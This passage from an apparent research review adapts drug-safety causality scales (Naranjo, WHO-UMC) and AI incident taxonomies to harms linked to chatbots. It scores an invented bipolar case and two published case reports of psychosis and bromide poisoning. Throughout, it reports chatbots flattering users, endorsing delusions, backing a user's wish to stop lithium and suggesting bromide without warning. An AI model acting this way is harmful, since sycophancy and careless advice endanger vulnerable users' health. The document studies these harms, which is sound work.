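*Digital Adverse Events*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a category for this kind of harm. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated with interaction with digital systems", especially conversational AI. The outcome may be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological. Like the medical definition of an adverse event, this one depends on timing and does not assume cause. The preprint rejects the popular label "AI-induced psychosis" because it implies more about cause than the evidence supports and is too narrow. The proposed category would also include emotional dependence, overreliance on a chatbot for knowledge, social withdrawal and harmful anthropomorphism (treating the chatbot as a person).

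Each event has a place on five axes:

- phenomenological domain, or what kind of experience or behaviour the event involves
- presumed mechanism, or how the interaction might have produced it
- severity
- user vulnerability
- system-level features

The last two axes would fill gaps. MedDRA has no place for a feature such as memory between chats, and IMDRF tells coders to leave existing illnesses out of the symptom codes. The second axis is riskier because requiring coders to enter a presumed mechanism makes them assume there was one. After a few hundred entries of "validation", a reader could easily mistake these assumptions for findings. The form should allow "none apparent", and coders should fill in this axis after the others.

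The definition is also narrower than "adverse event" in medicine, because its list of outcomes is almost entirely mental and social. If someone with epilepsy stops her medication on a chatbot's advice and has a fatal seizure, her decision might count as a behavioural outcome, but the seizure does not fit the list. The proposal would therefore work much better for harm caused by the conversation itself than for harm caused by following a chatbot's advice. Because the definition sets no time limit, a coder would have to decide whether a breakdown four months after the last chat is still "temporally associated". Drug safety staff face the same difficulty, but they can often use how long a drug stays in the body as a guide.

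### Taxonomies made for AI incidents

People who classify AI incidents started from the technology rather than the patient. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements that CSET's AI Harm Framework requires for an event to qualify as AI harm: an entity that experienced the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The framework also distinguishes tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

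Requiring a direct link between an AI system and a harm works well enough when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. But when someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, an annotator has to decide whether the chatbot caused the death, the hardest question in the case, before counting it. Pharmacovigilance deliberately leaves that question until after the case is recorded. A strict reading of "direct link" would exclude most of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected, and a loose reading would include nearly all of them.

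GMF (goals, methods and failures) is a scheme for classifying technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong inside it, and label each entry "known" or "potential". They can also attach the passage of text that supports the entry. Krawczyk and colleagues consider the scheme well suited to short, incomplete or noisy reports, as most reports about chatbots are. For a sycophantic chatbot, the transformer network (the architecture behind today's language models) would be a known method, and a flaw in training would be a potential failure. These labels apply only to the technical explanation, so an annotator could mark the flaw as "known" without knowing whether it harmed the user.

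MIT's AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. It describes the kind of cause but doesn't measure how strong the evidence for it is. Coders would label almost every chatbot case as AI, unintentional and after release, so this taxonomy barely distinguishes them. The domain taxonomy sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. If a chatbot endorses a user's delusion, a coder could classify the case under false information or under overreliance and unsafe use, depending on whether they look at the reply or at the user.

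Coders can apply the 24 subdomains consistently. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used them to classify 9,001 incidents from three public databases. In one incident, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. One language model coded every incident, and a smaller one independently coded a tenth of them. The two models' agreement on the type of risk, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 to 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main model's agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92 across all its labels. Agreement was high in both comparisons, but both models came from Anthropic and followed the same codebook, so they may share mistakes. Agreement on a category also doesn't establish whether the AI system caused the harm.

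Coding is much patchier in the AI Incident Database. The database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only basic details such as the title, date and alleged deployer. A search by harm category therefore misses every uncoded incident. Sidhu and colleagues accept having several taxonomies, since one describes why an incident occurred and another what harm followed. They worry more that categories will become outdated. For example, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on methods and written before transformers existed.

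### One invented case, coded three ways

In this invented case, Paul is 38 and has bipolar disorder, which lithium has kept stable for six years. He begins discussing a home-made battery with a general-purpose chatbot, and within five weeks the sessions run to six hours a night. The chatbot repeatedly calls his design a breakthrough. When he says that lithium dulls his thinking, it replies that he knows his own mind best. Paul stops taking the tablets, spends $6,000 on parts and comes to believe that he alone can end the world's energy shortage. He is in hospital for nine days. His sister reports the case, naming the chatbot but not the version. The company confirms the replies from its logs, but cannot tell whether Paul would have relapsed anyway.

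| What happened | MedDRA | Device codes | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| He believed he alone could end the shortage | Delusion of grandeur | A term from the mental health group | Probably intangible harm |
| He stopped lithium | Treatment noncompliance | No close match | Part of the description |
| He spent nine days in hospital | Recorded as an outcome, outside the dictionary | Hospitalization; worsening of an existing condition | Part of the description |
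| The chatbot praised the design and his judgement | No term | Incorrect or inadequate result, or "code not available" | The behaviour to which the harm must link |
| The company read the logs | No term | Log review; cause not established | No category |
| He spent $6,000 | No term | No code | Tangible harm, financial loss |

Someone who saw only the MedDRA terms would take Paul's case for an ordinary relapse in a man who stopped his treatment. "Treatment noncompliance" is accurate, but it makes the decision look like his alone, and the chatbot's reply about lithium is recorded only in the written narrative. If the hospital diagnoses mania, even the delusion may be left out of the coding, because MedDRA's coding advice is to prefer a firm diagnosis to its symptoms. The Delphi panel's proposed heading, "new mental health symptoms", would be even vaguer, and arguably wrong for Paul, since he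 has probably been manic before.

The device codes keep the chatbot's behaviour and the company's investigation, but coding its praise as an incorrect result loses most of what was wrong with it. The reply about lithium is not clearly incorrect as a statement, but it was dangerous because the man asking had bipolar disorder. The rule on health effects creates another problem. The company cannot confirm that the illness was related to the chatbot, so a strict coder would remove the delusion and the hospital stay, leaving a record of a faulty reply that harmed nobody. A more lenient coder would keep them, as IMDRF does with the bruises in the wheelchair case, and record the doubt as "cause not established". Lenient coding is clearly better here, though the company would normally make that choice.

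Under CSET's framework, the coding of Paul's case depends on whether the chatbot is directly linked to the harm. An annotator who thinks the logs are enough to show this will record an AI harm, with the $6,000 as tangible loss and the psychosis probably as intangible, though the hospital stay might persuade some annotators to call it an observable injury. Otherwise, the annotator will record no AI harm, and the case will not be counted. Either way, a doctor could not find Paul's case by searching the codes for grandiose delusions.

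A usable record of Paul's case would use MedDRA for the delusion ("Delusion of grandeur") and the stopped lithium, the device codes for the product's behaviour and the log review, and CSET for the lost money. It would also apply GMF's two labels separately to each step. The replies are "known" because the company has the logs, but their effect on Paul is only "potential". The record should also keep his sister's own words, as a drug report would, so that a later coder can return to them if a term for endorsing a delusion is ever created.

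## Causality scales and how far assessors agree

Even a full record of Paul's invented case lists the chatbot's effect on him only as "potential". Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient face the same uncertainty, and many use a published scale to judge how likely it is that the drug was the cause. Every assessor answers the same questions about timing, other causes and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug, and the answers determine a rating such as "possible" or "probable".

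### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), a research group in Toronto, presented one of the most widely used scales in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. It has ten questions, and the group told its raters to spend about 20 minutes on them. The points below come from a worksheet, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, on which "do not know" always scores 0. The last two columns give what must be true of a product for each question to work and the nearest equivalent for a chatbot.

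| Question | Yes | No | What must be true of the product | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do previous conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Other people took the same thing | Reports about a comparable model |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Use has a clear start | Date of first use, or of a change in use |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | The effect fades | Stopping the chats; no antagonist |
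| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | The product is the same the second time | Going back, if the model has not changed |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Assessors can rule out rival causes | The same question |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | An inert version exists | None |
| 7. Did tests find toxic levels in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | A known toxic level exists | None |
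| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Dose is measurable | Hours or messages, though illness can drive both |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Products fall into families | An earlier episode with any chatbot |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Somebody can observe the harm | A clinician's examination |

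Totals range from −4 to 13. A reaction is rated "definite" at 9 or more, "probable" at 5 to 8, "possible" at 1 to 4, and "doubtful" at 0 or less.

The questions about blood levels and placebos have no direct counterpart for chatbots. A transcript shows what a chatbot said, but nobody knows how much praise would be toxic. A placebo would have to be a chatbot without the suspected feature, given to someone who couldn't tell the difference. Researchers could build one for a trial, but a relative filing a report wouldn't have one. Together the two questions are worth only 2 of the 13 points, and they usually go unanswered for drugs too. The experts in Lopez and colleagues' study scored 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event from reports to the US drug regulator, and every pair got zero on questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, including these two. They rated 867 pairs doubtful, 685 possible, 10 probable and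 none definite, so a chatbot case rated no higher than "possible" would not be unusual.

The questions that seem easy to apply to chatbots cause more trouble. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, gives instructions for each question, and under these an event earns the 2 points for timing if it began any time after the first dose. Suppose a woman who has used a chatbot for two years slips on ice and breaks her leg. She scores 2 for timing, loses 1 because the ice explains the fall, and gains 1 because an X-ray confirms the break. Her total is 2, which makes the chatbot a "possible" cause of the broken leg. Few assessors would accept that, but it shows that a "possible" rating on this scale means little when people use a product for years.

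Question 3, on dechallenge, adds a point only if the improvement did not come from treating the underlying disease. If a hospital takes away a deluded man's phone and starts an antipsychotic on the same day, the question is almost impossible to answer. A failure to improve scores 0, the same as missing information, so a delusion that lasts a year after the final chat does not lower the chatbot's causality score.

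A positive rechallenge requires the event to clearly return when the patient restarts a similar dose. This is rare even for drugs. In a study of 2024 reports to the US regulator, described below, only 6,228 of 1,484,350 cases (0.4%) recorded a positive rechallenge. People return to chatbots far more readily than to a drug that made them ill, so useful rechallenges may be more common with chatbots, provided someone records which model they returned to.

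Naranjo and colleagues have a special rule for withdrawal reactions, which come from stopping a drug. The assessor reverses the two tests, treating a restart of the drug as the dechallenge and a second stop as the rechallenge. The rule suits users who suffered when a companion app began to behave differently. If the company restored the old version and their distress lifted, the assessor would award the dechallenge point.

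### The question about other causes

Question 5, which asks about other causes, can change the total score by 3 points. The questions on timing and rechallenge can change it by the same amount, and all the others have a smaller effect. An assessor can answer "no" to question 5 only after ruling out other causes through a complete evaluation. LiverTox's instructions add that a risk factor is not an alternative cause.

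Paul, who had bipolar disorder and stopped his lithium, shows how hard it is to tell a risk factor from an alternative cause. He scores 2 for timing and 1 because hospital doctors saw his illness. Bipolar disorder is a risk factor because it made him vulnerable, but it can also cause mania on its own. Stopping lithium could explain the relapse as well. Yet if the chatbot's reply persuaded him to stop, then stopping was how the chatbot harmed him and shouldn't count as an alternative cause. Depending on how an assessor answers the question about alternative causes, Paul's total is 2, 3 or 5. A total of 5 moves his case from "possible" to "probable".

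The Naranjo scale does not account for a cause that works through another cause. When someone is harmed by acting on a chatbot's advice, the scale's questions suit the link from the person's act to the injury fairly well, but they were not designed for the link from the chatbot's reply to the act. Assessors should therefore judge the two links separately.

Question 1 has a different weakness. Under LiverTox's instructions, a "yes" requires at least two published reports that describe the reaction in detail, or an entry in a reliable source such as a textbook or the package insert. Chatbots have no package insert, and the first patients to suffer any new harm lose the point because there are too few earlier reports. Whether a product can cause a harm at all is a question about many cases. For such questions, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization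 (WHO) on drug safety, uses the Bradford Hill criteria, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*. The criteria are a 1965 list of considerations, such as how strong and how consistent an association is.

### The WHO-UMC categories

UMC and WHO's drug-monitoring programme have a system for judging single reports without points. The assessor reads the whole report and picks the category whose conditions it meets. The conditions for the top three categories are below, and those for the first two are as given in *WHO-UMC causality categories*.

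| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Stopping the drug | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Response makes pharmacological or pathological sense | A specific, recognised kind of event; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Response is clinically reasonable | None; no rechallenge needed |
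| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | None |

Assessors use "unlikely" when the timing makes a link improbable and something else plausibly explains the event. They use "conditional" when they are waiting for more data, and "unassessable" when the information is too poor or contradictory to judge and nobody can improve it.

The Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC system both use timing, dechallenge, rechallenge, alternative causes and prior knowledge, but they combine them differently. The Naranjo scale adds up points, so points on one criterion can make up for a lack of points on another. A WHO-UMC category applies only if the case meets all its conditions, so the woman with the broken leg would be classified as "unlikely", which is the better answer.

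Moving a chatbot case from "possible" to "probable" usually depends on the patient's history. An assessor needs to know enough about earlier illness, drugs, sleep and life events to judge them unlikely explanations, and must also know what happened after the person stopped using the chatbot. A relative may know some of this, but a company looking at its logs will know very little. "Certain" is harder to reach because it requires an objective and specific disorder or a recognised pharmacological effect, and a delusion that grew during chats looks much like one that grew without them. Under these criteria, harm through conversation could hardly be rated certain even if the timing, dechallenge and rechallenge were all perfect.

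### Relatedness in device studies

European guidance for studies of medical devices has four levels. MDCG's *Safety reporting in clinical investigations of medical devices* (2020) comes from a group of representatives of the EU's member states, and is usually called MDCG 2020-10/1. Swissmedic's *Announcements on clinical trials with medical devices* (2023) asked Swiss studies to use a revised edition. Biotech Spain's *safety reporting for clinical investigations under the mdr* summarises the levels like this:

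- **Not related**
- **Possible:** the relationship is weak, but the assessor cannot rule it out completely
- **Probable:** the relationship is relevant, and no other cause reasonably explains the event
- **Causal relationship:** the relationship is beyond reasonable doubt

An uncertain assessor should choose "possible". Under the 2020 text, a serious event must be reported if either the investigator or the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study, rates it above "not related". The sponsor therefore can't keep a case out of the reports by disagreeing with the doctor who saw the patient. The drawback is that "possible" becomes a very broad category, covering both a remote suspicion and a strong case with one missing fact.

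The guidance also covers harm from study procedures separately from harm caused by the device. This distinction would help in chatbot studies because participants may be distressed by a weekly questionnaire about suicidal thoughts rather than by the chatbot.

### How far human assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 suspected reactions, drawn at random from 335 that five leading medical journals had published in 1978. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged each case using only the usual definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of raters agreed on roughly 40–60% of cases, and kappa (agreement beyond chance) was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Six weeks later they used the scale to judge the same cases in a new order. Agreement rose to 83–92%, and kappa to 0.69–0.86. Consistency was similar in a third round four months later, and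 in a test where three hospital physicians rated 28 new cases.

This was a large improvement, but the test was relatively easy because it used case reports from leading journals, which are much fuller than what a relative can usually supply. Agreement also doesn't make a judgement correct, and the researchers acknowledge that the observers "could also all be wrong". No independent test can establish which suspected reactions were real, so the researchers compared the ratings with a consensus of three experts, all among the paper's authors.

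Other researchers have found much lower agreement. LiverTox summarises a 2008 study by García-Cortés and colleagues, in which two reviewers used the Naranjo scale on 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed in 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. When they used RUCAM, a scale for liver injury, they agreed in 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. LiverTox attributes the Naranjo scale's limits in assessing liver injury to missing elements, such as a specific time to onset, criteria for recovery and a list of diagnoses to exclude.

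This finding is the most useful one for anyone designing a scale for chatbots. A scale for delusions could list rival causes to check, such as earlier mania, cannabis, lost sleep and stopped medication, and define what counts as improvement. Its designers could not yet confidently set a time window, because nobody knows how long such a delusion takes to form.

Assessors can also learn to agree on the WHO-UMC categories. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge cases from the US regulator's database. The target was modest, a kappa of 0.50 and no three-way splits, but the experts missed it in a first pilot of 46 judgements. After discussing their differences, they reached a kappa of 0.641 in a second pilot and 0.762 on the 337 judgements of the main study.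 About 61% of those 337 judgements were "unlikely", which is often easy to judge when a patient takes many drugs, and every case had exact start and end dates for each drug. Assessors of chatbot reports will probably agree less, at least until they have discussed their differences in the same way.

### Language models as assessors

Regulators receive more reports than experts can assess, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Ha and colleagues tested four models on their 337 judgements. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' majority view 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. It got about 90% of the "unlikely" judgements right but only 28% of the "possible" ones, rating 41% of those "unlikely" and 32% "probable". "Possible" was the model's weakest category, and it matters most here because most chatbot cases will probably belong in it.

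Lopez and colleagues split the Naranjo questions among several software agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels and wrote out their reasoning. A junior assessor then read that reasoning and assigned the points. The resulting classifications agreed with the experts' in 79.4% of the 1,562 pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. The same assessor had helped to produce the expert answers used for comparison, which could easily have raised the agreement. A single report supplied 371 of the pairs. Agreement was lowest on Question 5, with a kappa of 0.269. Naranjo's raters had also disagreed most on that question in 1981.

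LiverTox's instructions accept direct observation by a qualified person as objective evidence, which contradicts the agents' rule that a psychiatric disorder never receives the point for such evidence.

Smaller models did less well. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested three models built for medical text on 150 reports. The best model agreed with two human assessors on 63.3% of final Naranjo categories. Its agreement was 23.3% with what the paper calls the WHO-UMC algorithm, but the steps described belong to WHO's separate procedure for vaccines, so this figure doesn't show how well the model would apply the WHO-UMC categories above. The two humans reportedly agreed on every question in all 150 reports, which is hard to reconcile with every other study of human assessors. Most worryingly, the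 models tended to give confident answers where the humans had entered "unknown". In a chatbot report, where much is unknown, a model that did this would treat missing information as evidence.

*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of the vaccine procedure, found 71% agreement with a human expert for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Gemini 1.5. Stronger models than any in these studies now exist, so all of the figures may understate what a model can do today. Every study also used drugs or vaccines, and none addresses the conflict of interest that would arise if a chatbot company used its own model to judge whether that model had harmed someone.

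Some drug safety centres already use simpler software. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network, a program that combines probabilities, which the centre in Porto has used since 2018 to predict the grade its experts would give. The experts had chosen the same grade in 87.3% of the cases it graded "probable" and 71.4% of those it graded "definitive". When it was wrong, its grade was always one level too low. A network trained on experts' past judgements also reproduces their habits, and Porto's experts had no past chatbot cases to train it on.

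### What lay people call the cause

Relatives and journalists judge what caused a harm without a scale, and assessors often have only their accounts. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied such judgements in five experiments with just under 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated how far each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100, and also rated blame, foreseeability and whether the losses would have happened anyway.

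In the first experiment, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The second experiment varied who made the decisions. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user higher, at 82, and the AI at 62. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, they rated the AI at 78 and the user at 48, similar to the ratings when the AI chose only the method.

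The third experiment swapped the roles and is the closest to harm through advice. When an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, participants rated the human at about 83 and the AI at 57. When the AI only asked for money and the human chose the crime, the ratings were 92 and 25. If people judge medical advice the same way, they may put most of the responsibility on a patient who followed a chatbot's instructions. They may well blame a patient less than a hacker, though, since the patient is also the victim.

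The last two experiments changed who was involved in the story. In one, the developer had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the user lower than in the earlier stories but rated the AI about the same. In the other, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. Although the user had done exactly the same thing, their rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 when the AI had chosen the method.

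The participants knew what everyone had done, so they were choosing among known contributors. Someone assessing a chatbot user's delusion doesn't know whether the chatbot contributed. The experiments still show that mentioning a company or describing the software in more detail can change what people see as the cause. A reporting form should therefore ask relatives what happened and when, and record their opinion about the cause in a separate field. None of these ratings would satisfy the courts' own tests of causation.

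### The objection of false precision

The points are rough weights that people chose, so a score of 6 does not mean a 60% chance that the product was responsible. Nobody can check how many of the reactions rated "probable" were really caused by the product. Porto's network reported 83.15% confidence for a man who developed hives after taking an antibiotic, but that figure was the chance that an expert would choose "probable". It does not directly measure how likely it is that the antibiotic caused the hives.

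Naranjo and colleagues recommended using the score rather than the four categories, because their raters agreed more closely on the score. For chatbots this would strengthen the objection, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 may depend only on whether somebody kept a record, and the scale gives 0 both to a question that nobody could answer and to one that makes no sense for a conversation.

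The best defence of the scales is that they show the reasons for a judgement. When one doctor calls Paul's case "possible" and another calls it "probable" from general impression, a reader cannot tell why they differ. But if the doctors answer the ten questions and get scores of 2 and 5, the reader can see that they disagree only about his lithium and his bipolar disorder, and can ask for his medical records. Naranjo's team traced their raters' disagreements to question 5 this way.

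This defence is convincing only when assessors publish their answers, because a total score alone loses most of the benefit. For a chatbot case, they should give the evidence for each answer, such as a dated message or a hospital note, and mark the placebo and blood-level questions "not applicable" instead of "do not know". A WHO-UMC category is then the safer one-word summary, because a broken leg would not meet its conditions for "possible".

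## Case reports of chatbot harm, scored on the medical scales

A case report is a doctor's published account of a single patient. It usually contains far more detail than a report sent to a regulator, so it is a fair test of the causality scales. Two case reports from 2025 contain enough detail to score on both the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC categories. One describes a woman who became psychotic while using ChatGPT, and the other describes a man who poisoned himself with a salt substitute after consulting the chatbot. The doctors published no scores, so those below are only illustrations, given as ranges wherever a missing fact could change an answer.

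### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot.

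She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some mundane questions, but also tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

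The hospital stopped her methylphenidate, tapered her venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, cariprazine, which she took with a sedative for sleep. She went home seven days later with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the methylphenidate and venlafaxine. Ms A also went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it, some of them as a form of therapy. Three months later her delusions about her brother returned, and she came to believe ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

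Her chatbot use therefore did resume before the relapse, which makes the relapse look like a positive rechallenge. But much else had changed too.

| | Before the first admission | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another night awake | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate and venlafaxine | Taking both | Taking both again |
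| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine stopped |
| ChatGPT's part in the delusions | Encouraged them, with some warnings | Little encouragement |
| Time to discharge | Seven days | Three days |

A useful rechallenge restarts only the suspected cause and changes nothing else. Ms A resumed using a chatbot, a stimulant and an antidepressant, was no longer taking the drug that had cleared her delusions, and then slept badly. The chatbot was also a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues believe that her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, and they accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot. The relapse might even be evidence against the chatbot as a cause, since it suggests that Ms A could become psychotic without much encouragement. But a delusion that has formed once may need less encouragement to return.

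### Her score

On the Naranjo scale, with ChatGPT as the suspected cause of her first psychosis, Ms A's answers look like this:

| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | Her doctors knew of no comparable case in the psychiatric literature |
| 2. Timing | −1 to +2 | She became psychotic after starting to use ChatGPT, unless her idea about her brother was already a symptom |
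| 3. Stopping | 0 | She recovered on an antipsychotic |
| 4. Restarting | 0 to +2 | She relapsed after going back, but to a different model |
| 5. Other causes | −1 to 0 | Sleep loss, a stimulant or bipolar disorder might explain it |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | Not applicable |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | Not applicable |
| 8. Dose | 0 | No agreed measure |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | She had never used a chatbot |
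| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | Hospital staff observed her illness |
| **Total** | **−1 to 5** | **Doubtful to probable** |

Half of this six-point range comes from question 2, which covers timing. Ms A had already lost a lot of sleep when she first asked the chatbot about her brother. If she already believed that she was meant to find him, the psychosis had begun before the chatbot replied, and the case scores −1 on this question instead of +2.

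The fairest single score is probably 2, or "possible". Her conviction plainly grew during the night of chatting, so the case should get the points for timing. The evidence from the relapse is too muddled to add any points, and sleep loss or a first manic episode could explain the illness without a chatbot.

Methylphenidate, scored the same way as the suspect, would get a slightly higher total of 3, because psychosis is a recognised reaction to stimulants and so the drug gains the point for earlier reports. This ranking is not very convincing, because Ms A was apparently taking the drug before that week without becoming psychotic, and the scale has no question about that. Both suspects rate as "possible", and they may have acted together.

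Her sleep loss raises the same problem as Paul's stopped lithium, because ChatGPT may have caused some of it. The chatbot did not cause her 36 hours on call, but it may have kept her awake the following night.

Both admissions fall in the WHO-UMC category "possible". "Probable" requires other explanations to be unlikely, and a careful assessor could not say that of her sleep loss, her medicines and bipolar disorder. "Conditional" would also have been reasonable while her doctors were still checking for bipolar disorder, because a firm diagnosis would change the judgement.

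The chat log is the most informative evidence in the case, but it adds no points to the score. Question 10 is about objective evidence that the event happened, and nobody doubts that Ms A was psychotic. No question covers what the product did to her in the hours before. Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that ChatGPT had a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. They contrast this with patients who believe that the television is sending them messages, since a television does nothing to encourage that belief. They also note that delusions have long featured the technology of the day, so her belief that ChatGPT was testing her proves little by itself.

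Their reading of the log is persuasive about the content of her delusion, but it is much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. The log also contains ChatGPT's warnings and her efforts to get past them. A chatbot scale should add a point when the record shows that the product endorsed the belief before the person was firmly convinced of it. Ms A's case would probably score that point, although confirming it would require a date for her conviction as well as for the replies.

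### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. In his blood tests, the measured chloride and bicarbonate added up to more than the sodium, which is called a negative anion gap and should not normally happen. Within a day he was having visual and auditory hallucinations and had tried to escape. Doctors detained him and gave him intravenous fluids and the antipsychotic risperidone.

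When the patient improved, he told hospital staff about his diet. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he experimented on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The hospital's test had been measuring bromide as chloride. A more specific test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, against a normal maximum of 7.3.

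His case involves two causal questions, which have very different answers on the Naranjo scale.

| Question | Did bromide cause his illness? | Did ChatGPT lead him to eat bromide? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1; doctors knew the condition well a century ago | 0; none known |
| 2. Timing | +2; he fell ill after he started eating it | +2; by his account, he consulted ChatGPT beforehand |
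| 3. Stopping | 0 to +1; he recovered as it cleared, but also took risperidone | 0; his stay in hospital ended the experiment |
| 4. Restarting | 0; nobody tried | 0; nobody tried |
| 5. Other causes | 0 to +2; tests excluded most, but he lacked vitamin B12 | −1 to 0; he already wanted to give up chloride |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level | +1; far above normal | 0; no equivalent |
| 8. Dose | 0; no comparison | 0; no comparison |
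| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1; blood tests and observation | +1; the bromide in his blood |
| **Total** | **5 to 8, probable** | **2 to 3, possible** |

The evidence that bromide poisoned this man is about as strong as a single case can provide. In a trial cited in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, healthy volunteers who took the highest daily dose of bromide for 12 weeks reached levels of 340 to 390 milligrams per litre, which is below the toxic range. This man's level was more than four times as high. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* summarises cases in which infants treated with bromide for seizures had rashes or other ill effects at 890 to 1,230 milligrams per litre. The man also had new acne, unsteadiness and great thirst, which fit bromide poisoning. A lack of vitamin B12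 can cause psychosis, but it cannot explain the bromide in his blood.

His recovery is more informative than Ms A's. Like her, he took an antipsychotic, risperidone, which could explain his early improvement. But his blood results returned to normal over the same three weeks, and he stopped risperidone before he left hospital and was still well two weeks later. On the WHO-UMC system, the link between bromide and his illness is at least "probable", and an assessor could defend "certain" because his blood bromide level and negative anion gap are objective and specific evidence.

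The link between ChatGPT and the bromide rests mostly on the man's own account, given while he was recovering from psychosis. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to his conversation and could not tell whether he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The model mentioned that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test makes his story believable, but doesn't show whether he asked about food or about cleaning, where replacing chloride with bromide might be sensible.

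He may also have needed little persuading. He distilled his own water, kept to a very restrictive diet and had the idea of giving up chloride before he found a substitute. ChatGPT may have supplied the one dangerous detail he lacked, but he might soon have found it on a website anyway. The WHO-UMC category for this step is "possible" at best. "Unassessable" is arguably better, because the conversation that would settle the question is missing and his doctors do not expect ever to see it.

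An assessor who gave the whole case one score would likely focus on the blood test and rate the case "probable", and a reader would then take ChatGPT to be the probable cause. The judgement on ChatGPT can be no stronger than the judgement on the weaker of the two steps. The advice step's lower score is 2, which is no higher than the score for the chatbot user who slipped on ice and broke her leg.

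### The Wan lawsuit and the French reports

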